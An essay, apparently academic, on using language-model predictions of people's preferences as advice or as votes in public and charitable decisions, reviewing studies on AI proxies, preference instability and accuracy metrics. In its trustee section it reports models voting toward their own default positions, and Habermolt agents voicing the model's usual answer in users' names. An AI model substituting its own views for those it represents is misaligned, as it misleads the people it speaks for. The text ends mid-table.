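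Seeing where other people stood raised trust more than speaking at length did. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the argument, on which people accept defeat more readily the more they have taken part. But every participant cast a vote, so the experiment can't show whether losers would accept a count made up of predictions alone. The researchers also fixed the results, making everyone lose by choosing which profiles each person saw so that the average predicted support matched the announced decision. If a display can raise trust in a fixed result, losers' trust is poor evidence that they have good reason to accept the result.

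Anthis and colleagues found no significant difference in how fair people thought the procedure was between when they took part and when an agent spoke for them. This gives some support to those who favor letting models vote, though the budgets were an exercise and never took effect. Supporters can also point out that elections bind people who stayed at home, but those people had the chance to vote, and someone whose model voted for her did not. In a binding public decision, losing that chance seems a real loss, and showing her the model's accuracy score would not make up for it.

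### Raters who were never asked as citizens

Most raters are hired to do paid work, not to exercise a right, so they are not voters in the ordinary sense. If they only apply the designers' judgment or supply evidence, a model that predicts their answers takes no political power away from them. None of the four arguments gives a company much reason to stop predicting whether a rater would find a comment rude. Lazar and Manuali largely agree. They think equality and authorisation matter much more when a state uses force than when someone chooses conversational norms for a chatbot, and they see little harm in experiments with choosing such norms.

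This reply succeeds only because the predictions carry no authority of their own, so a company that relies on it can't also answer critics of its moderation rules by saying that the public has decided. It is tempting to do both because, as Coyne observes, published work mixes the different roles of annotators, generally without defending or even distinguishing them. Rules for a widely used chatbot are a harder case than labels for single comments, because they affect many people who had no part in making them and because a company may want the authority of a vote when its own is in doubt.

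A city that sets rents can treat predicted votes as evidence and let its council decide. A tenant then owes her rent because the council has the authority to set it. If the total of the predicted votes alone sets the rent, the city has to explain to her why a vote she never cast should count as her share in the decision.

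## The case for advice and for delegation that can be withdrawn

One remedy for the tenant whose rent was set by a vote she never cast is to let the council decide, with the predicted votes as advice. This leaves the council in charge and gives her no more power than she has over its other decisions. Another remedy is to let her appoint the model herself, see how it votes and overrule it when she disagrees. She is then in charge, because the model votes with authority she has lent it.

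### Predictions that inform a decision

Philosophers who write about predicting public opinion distinguish between using a model to learn something and making it part of a procedure, much as Coyne separates evidence from authority. A model is part of a procedure if a rule makes a decision depend directly on its output, as when a rent cap can't go ahead unless most of the predicted votes favour it.

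Predictions about groups and predictions about individuals have different uses. The council mostly needs group estimates, such as "about 60% of tenants would object", and it may get these from models that are often wrong about individual tenants. Individual predictions help with narrower jobs, such as finding people with unusual objections to invite to a hearing. Delegation requires them, because a model that is wrong about Ana is no use to her, even if it is right about tenants in general.

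Predicting preferences also differs from inferring values. A model might predict that Ana would oppose the cap, or infer from her answers that she cares most about her neighbours being able to stay. The inference is more useful to a council still designing its policy, since it may suggest a measure nobody has asked her about. It is also harder to check. Ana can easily say whether she opposes the cap, but an official who says a new policy serves her values has made several judgments for her. Even a correct account of what people want doesn't settle what to do. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* gives public preferences an important role where reasonable philosophical disagreement remains, but not where different ethical perspectives firmly agree.

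A council could use predictions to find objections before it publishes a policy, to check its belief that the policy is acceptable, or to justify the policy to the public. The last use is the easiest to abuse, and Revel and Pénigaud warn against using AI to rationalise political outcomes after the fact. Officials who have already made up their minds could run the models and mention the result only if it suits them. This would be harder if they had promised beforehand to publish the result whatever it was.

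Some evidence suggests that the public would welcome advice of this kind. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) found that 47.8% of people preferred AI assistance with decisions about spending local taxes, and 28.0% preferred human assistance. But *Population preferences for AI system features across eight different decision-making contexts* reports that people want a human to make the final decision when AI supports important decisions about them.

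### Choosing statements by predicted approval

Predictions can also help decide what people consider. Public consultations often collect more opinions than anyone will read, so someone has to reduce them to a short list. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) developed a way to do this using predicted approval, and in August 2024 they tried it on the views of 100 US residents about abortion.

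Each participant answered open questions and rated five example statements from 0 to 6 for how well they captured the participant's view. A language model, given these responses in its prompt, then predicted how the participant would rate any other statement. The aim was to produce five new statements, each representing the views of 20 people. The software grouped people with similar views, drafted a statement for each group and predicted everyone's rating of every draft. It kept the draft whose twentieth-highest predicted rating was highest, assigned it to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings of it, and repeated the process with the remaining 80.

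If the predictions and the drafting were perfect, the resulting list would be provably fair in a particular sense, which Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. With *n* people and *k* statements, the list fails if there is a group *S*, a statement *α* and a rating level *θ* such that

$$|S|\ge \frac{n}{k}\quad\text{and}\quad u_i(\alpha)\ge\theta>u_i(\omega(i))\ \text{ for every } i \text{ in } S$$

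Here *u_i* is person *i*'s rating and *ω(i)* is the statement on the list that represents person *i*. In the pilot, a failure would mean, for example, that 20 or more people all rated the same other statement 5 or higher and their own assigned statements below 5.

Fish and colleagues then showed the five statements to 100 new people. They matched 20 people to each statement in the way that made the ratings as high as possible, and 84 of the 100 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". For five statements that a language model wrote after reading all the original answers in one go, the number was 78. So most of the success didn't depend on the elaborate procedure. The matching also flatters both lists, since it used people's actual ratings to find each of them a suitable statement. (Across all ten statements, the average rating was only 2.74.)

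The software had predicted the ratings of the original participants, who never saw the finished statements, and not those of the new people. The pilot therefore shows that the list covered the range of opinion well, which is what an adviser needs, but not that the models represented each original participant correctly.

For high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest a rule of "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on the five statements and also on statements written by other participants, and the list would stand only if none of those statements revealed a failure of the kind defined above. This protects people even if the language model is badly wrong, because the check uses real votes. In the pilot, the largest group with a shared complaint had five members, well short of the 20 needed, though the only rival statements were those on the other list. The drawback is that a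 complete check among 100 participants would require each of them to judge more than 100 statements. If software picked out a few for them to judge, they would again depend on its predictions.

### When advice settles the matter

Advice that people always follow is in practice a decision, but it isn't easy to tell when advice has become one. A council that has followed the predictions 200 times in a row may have stopped thinking, or the advice may have been good every time. Councillors could test this fairly easily by writing down a provisional decision before they see the prediction. If they abandon it every time the two differ, the predictions are determining the outcome.

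Advice can also narrow the options before anyone decides. The dispatcher at 412 Food Rescue could choose freely among the twelve places that the predicted votes had put on the list, but knowing that people at another place loved peaches was no use. Designers can reduce the problem by letting the decision-maker look beyond the list and by adding some options at random.

Even so, advice has a practical advantage in public decisions. Officials are paid to attend to these decisions, and the public can remove them if they don't, while someone who delegates to a model has to supervise it in her spare time.

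### Appointing a model

Advice does not help a person who wants more say than occasional elections give her. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* points out that legislators can rewrite a bill and vote on it repeatedly, while citizens usually get a single yes-or-no vote on fixed wording. Citizens are too numerous and too busy to do what legislators do, but a model that had learned their preferences could do it for them. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) found that models of Brazilian participants predicted their choices between policies better than party lines did, which gives some reason to think this is feasible.

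Researchers have described at least four versions of such a representative. *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (Grandi, 2018) imagines "voting avatars" that would debate and vote on behalf of each citizen. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025; first presented at a workshop in 2023) describes models trained to take over part of a group discussion. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes models that would vote on behalf of people who own shares through a mutual fund. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public website where people's AI agents deliberate without them.

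| Design | What the person supplies | What the model does | When the person can step in | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting avatars | Some votes of her own each month, emails, social media posts, conversations | Follows debates and votes daily | At any time | Nothing |
| Digital representatives | A written opinion on the question | Writes her criticism of a draft group statement | Never | Other models' judgments of the criticisms and the final statements |
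| Shareholder representatives | Background, policy preferences and reasons | Votes on company proposals | Before meetings, by adding her views, and after votes, by correcting the model; no stated veto | Nothing |
| Habermolt | An interview, which the agent saves as notes | Writes opinions, proposes group statements and ranks them | At any time, by editing or withdrawing what the agent wrote | Similarity of opinions, frequency of revisions, AI ratings of the results |

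Grandi presents the idea as a short story about a citizen called Sylvia, who receives a list of the day's votes each morning and usually ignores it. One evening she notices that her avatar has suggested voting against extra visas for refugees from Mars, based on some dubious articles she opened out of curiosity. She spends five minutes explaining her position, which helps her work out what it is. Unlike users of the later designs, Sylvia still casts some votes herself every month. Grandi includes these votes to train the avatar, but they would also show her how often it predicts her votes wrongly.

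Jarrett and colleagues worked with records of British groups of three to five people. Each member wrote an opinion on a political question, a language model drafted a group statement, each member criticised the draft, and the language model revised it. The digital representative replaced a member only at the criticism stage. Jarrett and colleagues argue that it represents her well, even without using her words, if the group ends up with a statement that its members would find, on average, as satisfactory as the one they would have reached with her.

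This definition sensibly ignores differences of style, but it could excuse serious mistakes. If the procedure tends to disregard a lone dissenter, a model can misrepresent the dissenter's view without changing the result. Jarrett and colleagues noticed that their drafting model disregarded unusual criticisms. In one example, a participant worried that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad. The smaller trained model wrote that the draft "captures the nuances of the issue well", while the larger one mentioned the worry. When trained models replaced all the members of a group, the members' predicted satisfaction with the final statement fell little or not at all, but nobody asked the members themselves. Jarrett and colleagues say that their representatives are for simulation and should not replace human accountability.

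Shareholders are a more natural case for delegation, because most small investors already leave their votes to a fund manager who knows little about their views. Under the proposal by Fulay and colleagues, the fund would work out its investors' support for a company proposal as

$$\text{support}=\sum_i v_i P_i,\qquad v_i=\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

where *s_i* is the amount that investor *i* has in the fund and *P_i* is the model's probability that she would vote in favour. The fund could then split its votes in that proportion or cast them all with the majority. Each investor would get a notice of how her representative voted and why, and could correct it for the future.

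Few investors may sign up. When the fund manager Vanguard let investors choose a voting policy from a menu, only 2% of eligible investors did. If a fund counted only the people who had appointed a model, a small and probably unusual group would speak for everyone. Giving every investor a model automatically would leave most of them with one they hadn't appointed. Fulay and colleagues also hope that better models will eventually vote as an investor would if she had time to study each proposal. That would make the model harder to overrule, because an investor who disliked a vote couldn't easily tell whether the model was wrong about her or had correctly predicted what she would think after a week of reading. They suggest that the model could show her its conclusion and reasoning for her to confirm, but this would take some of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

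### How often people overrule their representatives

Habermolt provides the most direct evidence, because its users can change almost everything. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. At intervals she chooses, it looks through the open deliberations, joins those where it judges its notes sufficient, and writes an opinion in her name. Agents also propose statements for the group and rank one another's proposals, and a voting rule determines the winner from the rankings. The user can edit or withdraw an opinion or ask for a rewrite, and the site then recalculates the result. A weekly email directs her to the recent action that another language model rates most likely to misrepresent her.

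Of the 91 users whose agents on the site had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. Other results make it doubtful that the remaining 83 were satisfied. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes resembled one another more than opinions that followed an interview on the topic (an average similarity of 0.745 compared with 0.649, where 1 means identical in direction). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive. These results suggest that the agents often supplied the language model's usual answer instead of their users', although the comparison includes only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and similar wording can hide different views.

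In the few corrections that Low and colleagues examined, users often softened claims that were too strong, for instance by changing "essential" to "supporting", perhaps because the agents had been instructed to state a clear position and avoid hedging. In three of the twelve exchanges, the user gave up without saving a new version. One of these users had objected that Soviet central planning failed, and the rewrite conceded this but still argued for world government. About half of the users' criticisms followed an email about actions the researchers had flagged as risky, so we can't tell from these criticisms how often ordinary opinions contain such mistakes.

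A correction also leaves most of the agent's earlier work unchanged. It usually updates the agent's notes, which affects future opinions, but any similar mistakes in past deliberations remain until the user finds them. Low and colleagues observe that this burden grows with the agent's activity, so the people who delegate most have the most to check.

Getting people to look more often may not be enough. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, had 12 people in the UK help to build agents that represented their preferences about household energy. Ten of them strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. But when people and agents answered new questions separately, agreement ranged from almost none to complete. The agents never chose "neither", although people sometimes did. On a proposal to slow the charging of electric cars when renewable power was scarce, every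 agent that took the opposite side from its person was in favour. Nobody could have spotted this pattern by looking at one agent. Some participants had also preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds, so an answer that a person approves after reading it may not be one she would have given. (Fell points out that people's views on unfamiliar topics shift, so the separate answers aren't a fixed standard either.)

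People seem to keep some control when a system asks them each time. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants chose in each of 392 trials whether to reject the AI's help, check its work or delegate fully. They delegated fully in only 12.2% of trials, and even when they trusted the system highly, they kept some control 79.3% of the time. The experiment wasn't about voting, and its participants were already present and paying attention. Still, it suggests that Habermolt's users revised so little partly because they had to return to the site to do so. All of Fell's participants also wanted, at first, an agent that would advise them and act only with explicit permission.

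Asking permission for every vote would defeat the purpose of delegating, but a person could answer a small random sample of questions herself, as Sylvia in effect does. She should answer before seeing the model's answer, so that it doesn't sway her. If the model is wrong on one question in five, there is about an 11% chance that ten such checks reveal no mistake, and about a 1% chance with twenty. She could answer twenty questions a year without much effort, and the results would help her decide whether to keep the model, though the sample could easily miss the bad vote she cares about most.

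For votes that matter, the system needs a rule for when the person doesn't reply. If it counts the predicted vote by default, busy people will rarely use their right to overrule it, but if it abstains, the low turnout that delegation was meant to fix will return. Counting the vote seems acceptable when the person can still undo it, as on Habermolt, where deliberations have no automatic end and the site recalculates the result after each edit. A shareholder can't change her vote once the meeting is over, and a notice that arrives afterwards only helps with the next one. When a vote is binding and hard to reverse, the model should abstain unless the person has confirmed its choice, even if this lowers turnout.

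## Whether there is an answer to predict

A person can correct her model's votes only if she knows what she thinks. Some of the people in Fell's study gave up their own answers after reading their agents' answers, which suggests they had no firm view to begin with. Ana has judged about 100 pairs of recipients, but she has never considered whether a pantry that turns away families without identity papers should still get bread. A prediction of her answer can be right or wrong only if there is an answer to predict.

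Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, describes three views of what people do when they state a preference. In the first, a preference is like body temperature, which exists before anyone measures it, even if the reading is a little off. In the second, it is like the multiplication table, which people simply know. In the third, it is like a strike in baseball, which doesn't exist until the umpire calls it. Slovic thinks the evidence favours the third view, called preference construction, in which people often form a preference while they answer, from whatever the question brings to mind.

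### One person, two rankings

The best-known evidence comes from gambling experiments. One male student considered these two bets, with points that he could later exchange for money:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35 in 36, wins 400 | 1 in 36, loses 100 | +386 |
| Long shot | 11 in 36, wins 1,600 | 25 in 36, loses 150 | +385 |

He chose the safe bet all three times he was offered the pair, but he set a higher price on the long shot each time. The lowest price at which he would sell the safe bet was always 400 points, while for the long shot it was 500, 650 and 550. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of the interview that followed, he says he is satisfied with both his choices and his prices.

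Most people did something similar. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had 173 students choose from six such pairs and later price each bet. Of these students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it. Carelessness is unlikely to produce such a lopsided pattern. The students also felt as strongly about the choices they later reversed as about the rest, so they don't seem to have been indifferent.

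Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and then lower it to allow for the risk, usually by too little. People who choose between two bets have no such starting point and pay more attention to the odds. It isn't obvious which method, if either, reveals what the student really prefers.

The same thing happens with public decisions. Slovic describes a choice between two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. When people chose directly, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the programmes with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Voter models trained on the direct choices would therefore adopt that programme, and models trained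 on the fill-in answers would reject it by a large margin, though every model might be perfectly accurate. The employee at 412 Food Rescue who stressed travel time in her comparisons and poverty in her written rule may be a similar case.

Grether and Plott tried to discredit the finding of preference reversals in experiments run by economists with better incentives, but the reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated them in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Raters get plenty of repetition, but usually no feedback or penalties. Slovic's claim that people construct their preferences concerns options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. It needn't apply to whether Ana prefers tea to coffee, but it seems to apply to most moral questions she has never faced.

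### Raters who see the same case again

Kidney allocation is closer than gambles to a rater's work, because participants compare pairs of patients much as Ana compares recipients. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, and people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six comparisons, with the patients' positions and the order of the facts shuffled so that people would be less likely to recognise them.

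In the larger of the two studies, with 52 people in the analysis, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three comparisons where almost everyone agreed. On the three that divided people, they gave it 86% to 88% of the time. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer to any of the six. (The scale is less generous than it looks. Someone who tossed a coin at each of twenty presentations would score about 59%, because the "usual" answer is whichever came up more often.)

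A rater's inconsistency limits how well any model can predict her answers. Suppose Ana picks the shelter 86% of the time in some hard case. A model can do no better than predict "shelter" every time, which will match her answer 86% of the time. Two of her answers will match only about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²), so the model will agree with her more often than her repeated answers agree. For this reason, some researchers report normalized accuracy, which divides the model's agreement with a person by the person's agreement with her own repeated answers.

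Haste doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. On one of the hard comparisons, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. People were least consistent when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests that many of these were close calls. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who is indifferent between two patients can pick a different one each time and still be following the same policy. The accurate prediction for that person is a 50% chance of each answer, and neither answer is the correct one.

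People looked much less consistent when Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' answers to every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the models of different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions, and models fitted to a single session differ more by chance. The researchers also tried the method on an imaginary participant who always followed a fixed rule, and this participant's session models agreed on only 89% of pairs. So about half of the disagreement between a person's own models may come from fitting them to so few answers.

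A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found about the same amount of inconsistency. Its 404 participants completed three to five sessions and departed from their usual answers about 6% to 20% of the time, more often on harder comparisons. Models fitted to individuals were wrong more often about less consistent people, with an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent. For the least consistent group, errors also tended to increase as more questions passed since training. The sessions all took place within about two weeks, but a food charity would probably want to use its voter models for months.

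### Rules that a weighted sum misses

Some of this apparent wavering may be error in the model. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews in which 20 members of the US public explained their decisions about who should get a kidney. Half of them used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum can't express. For example, some counted years on the waiting list only from about the fifth year, because the interviewers had told them that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

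Suppose one patient has waited four years and another two, and in a second case the waits are eight years and six. The simple formula uses only the difference, two years, so it gives waiting the same importance in both cases. A person with a five-year threshold ignores waiting in the first case but not in the second. She is inconsistent by the formula's standard, though she applied the same rule both times. Other participants cared whether a patient had children but not how many, or counted children only if the patient was young, or ignored any difference they thought too small to matter. A more flexible model could learn rules like these from enough answers.

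It could not do the same for people who had not settled on a rule. Four of the 20 changed their minds about whether a fact was relevant while explaining it. One had dismissed patients' future working hours but then used them as a sign of quality of life. Six expressed doubt about their judgments, and some wanted to know more about the patients. Someone who guesses differently about the missing facts each time will give different answers, with good reasons for each.

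### Noise, wording and second thoughts

When Ana says "shelter" on Monday and "pantry" on Thursday, she may have wavered over a close call. If so, a model can still predict how likely she is to give each answer, and it seems fair to count her most frequent answer as her vote. In the hard case above, a single real ballot would differ from that answer 14% of the time, so a good model might represent her settled leaning better than one ballot would.

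A rater's answer can also depend on how the question is worded. The 2006 book *The Construction of Preference* reports that people are far more likely to agree to a medical procedure if they hear that 90% of patients are alive five years later than if they hear that 10% are dead. Asking many times doesn't help, because the same wording pushes the answer the same way each time. A model could correctly predict that a rater will give contradictory answers to the two wordings. There is then no correct prediction of what the rater thinks until somebody settles the wording, and whoever does so influences the result in a way that accuracy scores won't reveal.

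Or she may have thought about it and changed her mind. In that case she meant both answers when she gave them, and a model trained on Monday's answer is out of date by Thursday. In the follow-up study by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, many participants relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. They may have been getting tired, which would be a reason to trust their earlier answers, or working out what mattered to them, which would be a reason to trust the later ones. The researchers conclude that you can't tell which from a record of choices, and that designers need to ask people for their reasons.

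Experiments can partly separate the three explanations. Repeating a question unchanged measures wavering, and rewording it without changing the facts measures the effect of wording. To test for a real change of mind, researchers can offer a new argument and see whether the new answer lasts. Few studies do all of this. Even Boerstler and colleagues shuffled the layout between repeats, so a little of the apparent wavering may be a response to the order of the facts.

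In research on seriously ill patients, whether preferences count as stable depends heavily on the measure. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, found 24 studies with usable figures, and in 17 of them more than 70% of preferences about end-of-life treatment were stable. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 newer studies and concluded that such preferences are unstable, because in 10 of them at least half of the patients changed their preferences.

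These reviews conflict less than their titles suggest. Murali and colleagues count a patient as having changed if any answer differed during the study, and in the better studies the share of patients who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional interview. Patients who wavered without changing their underlying preference would produce a pattern like this. A patient who gives her usual answer 90% of the time has an 18% chance of being counted as changed over two interviews, and a 52% chance over seven.

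Some changes in preference were associated with patients' health, mood and understanding of their illness, so wavering is probably not the whole explanation. In one study, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards wanting aggressive treatment. It is hard to argue that a model of such a patient should predict the answer she gives while she misunderstands her prognosis. Auriemma and colleagues also found that preferences were steadier among people who had already planned their future care. Thinking a question through may settle people's answers, but people with settled answers may also be more inclined to plan.

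### Which answer the model should predict

Even if Ana has a firm answer now, she might give a different one after a briefing or a long argument. A designer has to decide which answer a predicted vote should match.

| Target | What happens before the answer | How to check a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | Ana reads the question | Ask her |
| Informed answer | She learns the relevant facts | Brief her, then ask |
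| Answer after discussion | She also hears and answers other people's arguments | Hold the discussion, then ask |
| Answer that serves her interests | Someone else works out what is good for her | Nothing she says settles it |

Most of the accuracy figures for voter models use the immediate answer, which is by far the cheapest to collect. Revel and Pénigaud note that ordinary opinion polls have the same limitation, and that the political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in response. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample answers a survey, studies and discusses the issue, then answers again. The result describes what the public *would* think under better conditions.

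A model with this target would have to guess how Ana would respond to arguments she has never heard, and her past comparisons contain little evidence about that. Records of people's answers before and after real discussions would help, but Ana might reach a different conclusion with a different group. An informed answer has a milder version of the same problem, because somebody has to choose which facts she hears. If the charity tells her about the pantry's identity checks but not that the shelter received a delivery yesterday, it has largely determined her answer.

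Aiming at a person's interests changes the model's role from delegate to trustee. In political theory, a delegate votes as her constituents would, while a trustee uses her own judgment about what is best. Edmund Burke defended trustees in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who sacrifices his judgment to their opinion betrays them. Some proposals for AI fall between the two roles. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "extrapolated volition", which means following the values people would hold if they were better informed and more rational and had more time to think.

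Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested how much the choice matters. They had GPT-4o write profiles of 100 imaginary Americans, then had four language models vote for each of them on a range of policies. As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for that person. In one version, it gave each option a score for the short term and another for the long term, and the researchers combined them as

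$$U=\alpha\,u_{\text{short}}+(1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{long}}$$

where *α* is the weight on the short term. The trustee voted for the option with the higher total. Suppose that for some voter "yes" scores 40 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and "no" scores 60 and 50. With *α* = 0.8, "no" wins by 58 to 46. With *α* = 0.2, "yes" wins by 64 to 52. Nothing about the voter has changed, and she did not choose *α*.

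Average support for increasing immigration was 59% when the models acted as delegates and 92% when they acted as trustees who favoured the long term. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. On contested policies, each model's votes as a trustee moved towards its default, the position it took when it had no voter to represent. GPT-4o's votes matched its default for 63% of the profiles as a delegate and 83% as a trustee. The pattern was clearer in the larger models, so it isn't obvious that more capable models would avoid it.

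Fulay and colleagues see a possible benefit on questions where experts largely agree, such as vaccination, because the trustees moved towards the experts on those questions. But the models' defaults already agreed with the experts on all of them. A trustee that reverted to its default would have produced the same result, so the experiment is weak evidence that the models reasoned their way to better votes. The voters were also invented, so nobody can check whether either kind of vote served them.

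For many raters, the trustee's target hardly makes sense. Ana, for example, is deciding where other people's bread should go, so her own interests are barely involved. A trustee could instead look for the best decision about the bread, but that decision would be the same whichever rater the trustee represented, so a model of Ana would serve no purpose.

### How far the usual replies reach

Supporters of predicted votes can argue that many judgments are steady enough to predict, and the 99% figure for clear kidney cases supports them. But almost everyone agreed on those cases, so a committee could have used any one participant's model, or a simple rule. Predicted votes are most useful where people disagree, and in these studies people wavered more on the cases that divided them. Still, people can disagree without wavering. People on opposite sides of the abortion debate are often quite sure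 of their views, and on each of the hard kidney cases, between 15 and 23 of Boerstler's participants never changed their answer. Such people have an answer to predict, even on a divisive question.

A more ambitious reply is that real votes are constructed too. They depend partly on how the ballot question is worded and which considerations campaigns emphasize, and some voters decide only in the polling booth. Revel and Pénigaud hold that no collective will exists independently of the procedures people use to find it. If construction ruled out predicted votes, it would seem to rule out elections as well.

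This reply shows that predicting Ana's answer doesn't require her to have a ready-made opinion. She only has to be someone who *would* answer in a certain way, or with a certain probability, if asked a particular question in particular conditions. But the two kinds of vote still aren't equivalent. In an election, voters construct their own answers to a question that everyone can read. When a model answers for Ana, she constructs nothing, and if her answer would have depended on what came to mind, the designers have partly decided what that was.

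The reply therefore works well for a new mix of familiar facts on which Ana's answer would be clear. It works less well for close calls, where the prediction should be near 50%, and least well for the pantry's identity checks, because Ana would have to decide for the first time how much they matter. A charity that used language models could put such a question to Ana's model in several fair wordings. If the answers differed, the charity should ask her or leave her vote out. Matching answers would not prove that Ana has a view, since the consistency might come from the model rather than from her.

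## How well models predict answers to new questions

Ana's record contains nothing about identity checks, but her voter model will still produce a percentage if the charity asks about them. Whether that percentage reflects Ana's views at all depends on what the model uses in place of the missing answers.

### Extrapolation error

In the bread example, Ana's model gave the shelter a 73% chance. Suppose the charity now adds a feature to its list, which equals 1 if a recipient turns away families without identity papers and 0 if it doesn't. The pantry has a 1 and the shelter has a 0. If *w* is Ana's weight on the new feature, the sum for the shelter changes from 1.0 to

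$$1.0 - w$$

If *w* is −2, the chance that Ana picks the shelter is 95%. If *w* is 0, it stays at 73%. If *w* is +1.5, perhaps because she thinks checks stop people from collecting food twice, it falls to 38%. None of the 100 or so pairs she judged differed on this feature, so the formula always multiplied *w* by zero, and every value of *w* fits her answers equally well.

The result is extrapolation error, the error a voter model makes because a new question differs from those it learned from. More data like the old data doesn't reduce it. Another thousand comparisons about distance and waiting time would make the estimates of those two weights more precise but leave *w* as uncertain as before, while a dozen comparisons involving identity checks would quickly narrow *w* down.

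Familiar features can cause the same problem if they always varied together. If all the distant recipients in Ana's comparisons were in poor areas and none of the nearby ones were, the model can learn only the combined effect of distance and poverty from her answers. It may predict such cases very well but have no basis for predicting how she would treat a recipient in a poor area nearby.

The software needs a value for *w*, and it takes one from a prior, which is an assumption built in before it processes Ana's answers. Many fitting methods keep a weight near zero unless the data support another value, so identity checks have little or no effect on the prediction. A model that shares structure between people would use the other raters' weights. If forty of them had judged cases with identity checks and their average weight was −2, the model would give Ana a weight close to −2, perhaps adjusted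 towards the raters whose other answers resemble hers. Without her own answers on identity checks, this is a sensible guess, and probably better than zero for most people. But if Ana's true weight is +1.5, the model will assign 95% probability to an answer she probably wouldn't give.

A language model has no explicit *w*. Its prior is what it learned in training about how people answer such questions, and Ana's record may shift that prior a lot or hardly at all. Researchers can measure the shift by asking the model the same question with and without her record in the prompt. Few of the early accuracy figures included this comparison.

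### Three ways to score a prediction

Raw accuracy is the share of answers that a model gets right. For answers on a scale, researchers usually give partial credit:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1-\frac{|\text{person's answer}-\text{predicted answer}|}{\text{highest possible answer}-\text{lowest possible answer}}$$

If Ana answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model predicts 6, the model scores 0.83. This scoring gives so much partial credit that a model that always predicts 4 scores 0.71 when people's answers are spread evenly over the seven points.

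Normalized accuracy divides a model's raw accuracy by people's agreement with their own repeated answers. This raises every score, including those of models that use no information about individual people.

For a single question, the correlation between many people's answers and the model's predictions measures how well the model distinguishes between those people. The correlation is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the answers, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

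Suppose that 80 of 100 raters would answer yes to a question, 20 would answer no, and people repeat their own answers 85% of the time. One model predicts yes for everybody. Another correctly identifies 14 of the 20 who would say no, but wrongly predicts no for 14 of the 80 who would say yes.

| | Raw accuracy | Normalized accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts yes for everybody | 80% | 94% | None (usually scored as 0) |
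| Identifies most of the dissenters | 80% | 94% | 0.47 |

The accuracy scores are identical, even though the model that predicts yes for everybody has learned nothing about any individual. If its predictions counted as votes, all 20 dissenters would be recorded as voting yes, despite the model's high accuracy score.

A model's predictions can also correlate well with people's answers and still produce the wrong votes. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two people who rate their own lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that predicts 3 for both is off by one point each time. So is a model that predicts 3 and 5, but it puts the two people in the right order. The right order isn't enough for a yes-or-no vote, because a model that shifts everyone upwards will turn some no votes near the middle into yes votes.

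Some papers calculate the correlation across many questions for one person. This correlation is usually much higher, because some statements get more agreement than others from nearly everyone, and a model can learn which ones without knowing anything about the person.

### Interviews and long questionnaires

The best-known evidence that language models can predict individuals comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on social issues. The researchers put each person's transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person, a setup often called a digital twin. The original version of the paper reported a normalized accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey,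 a long-running survey of American attitudes. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) compares this with about 70% for models given only people's demographics, such as age, sex and race, and concludes that the interview added roughly 15 points.

Park and colleagues have since rewritten the paper around a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and added the comparisons that one would want. These are the raw scores on 150 questions from the survey:

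| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
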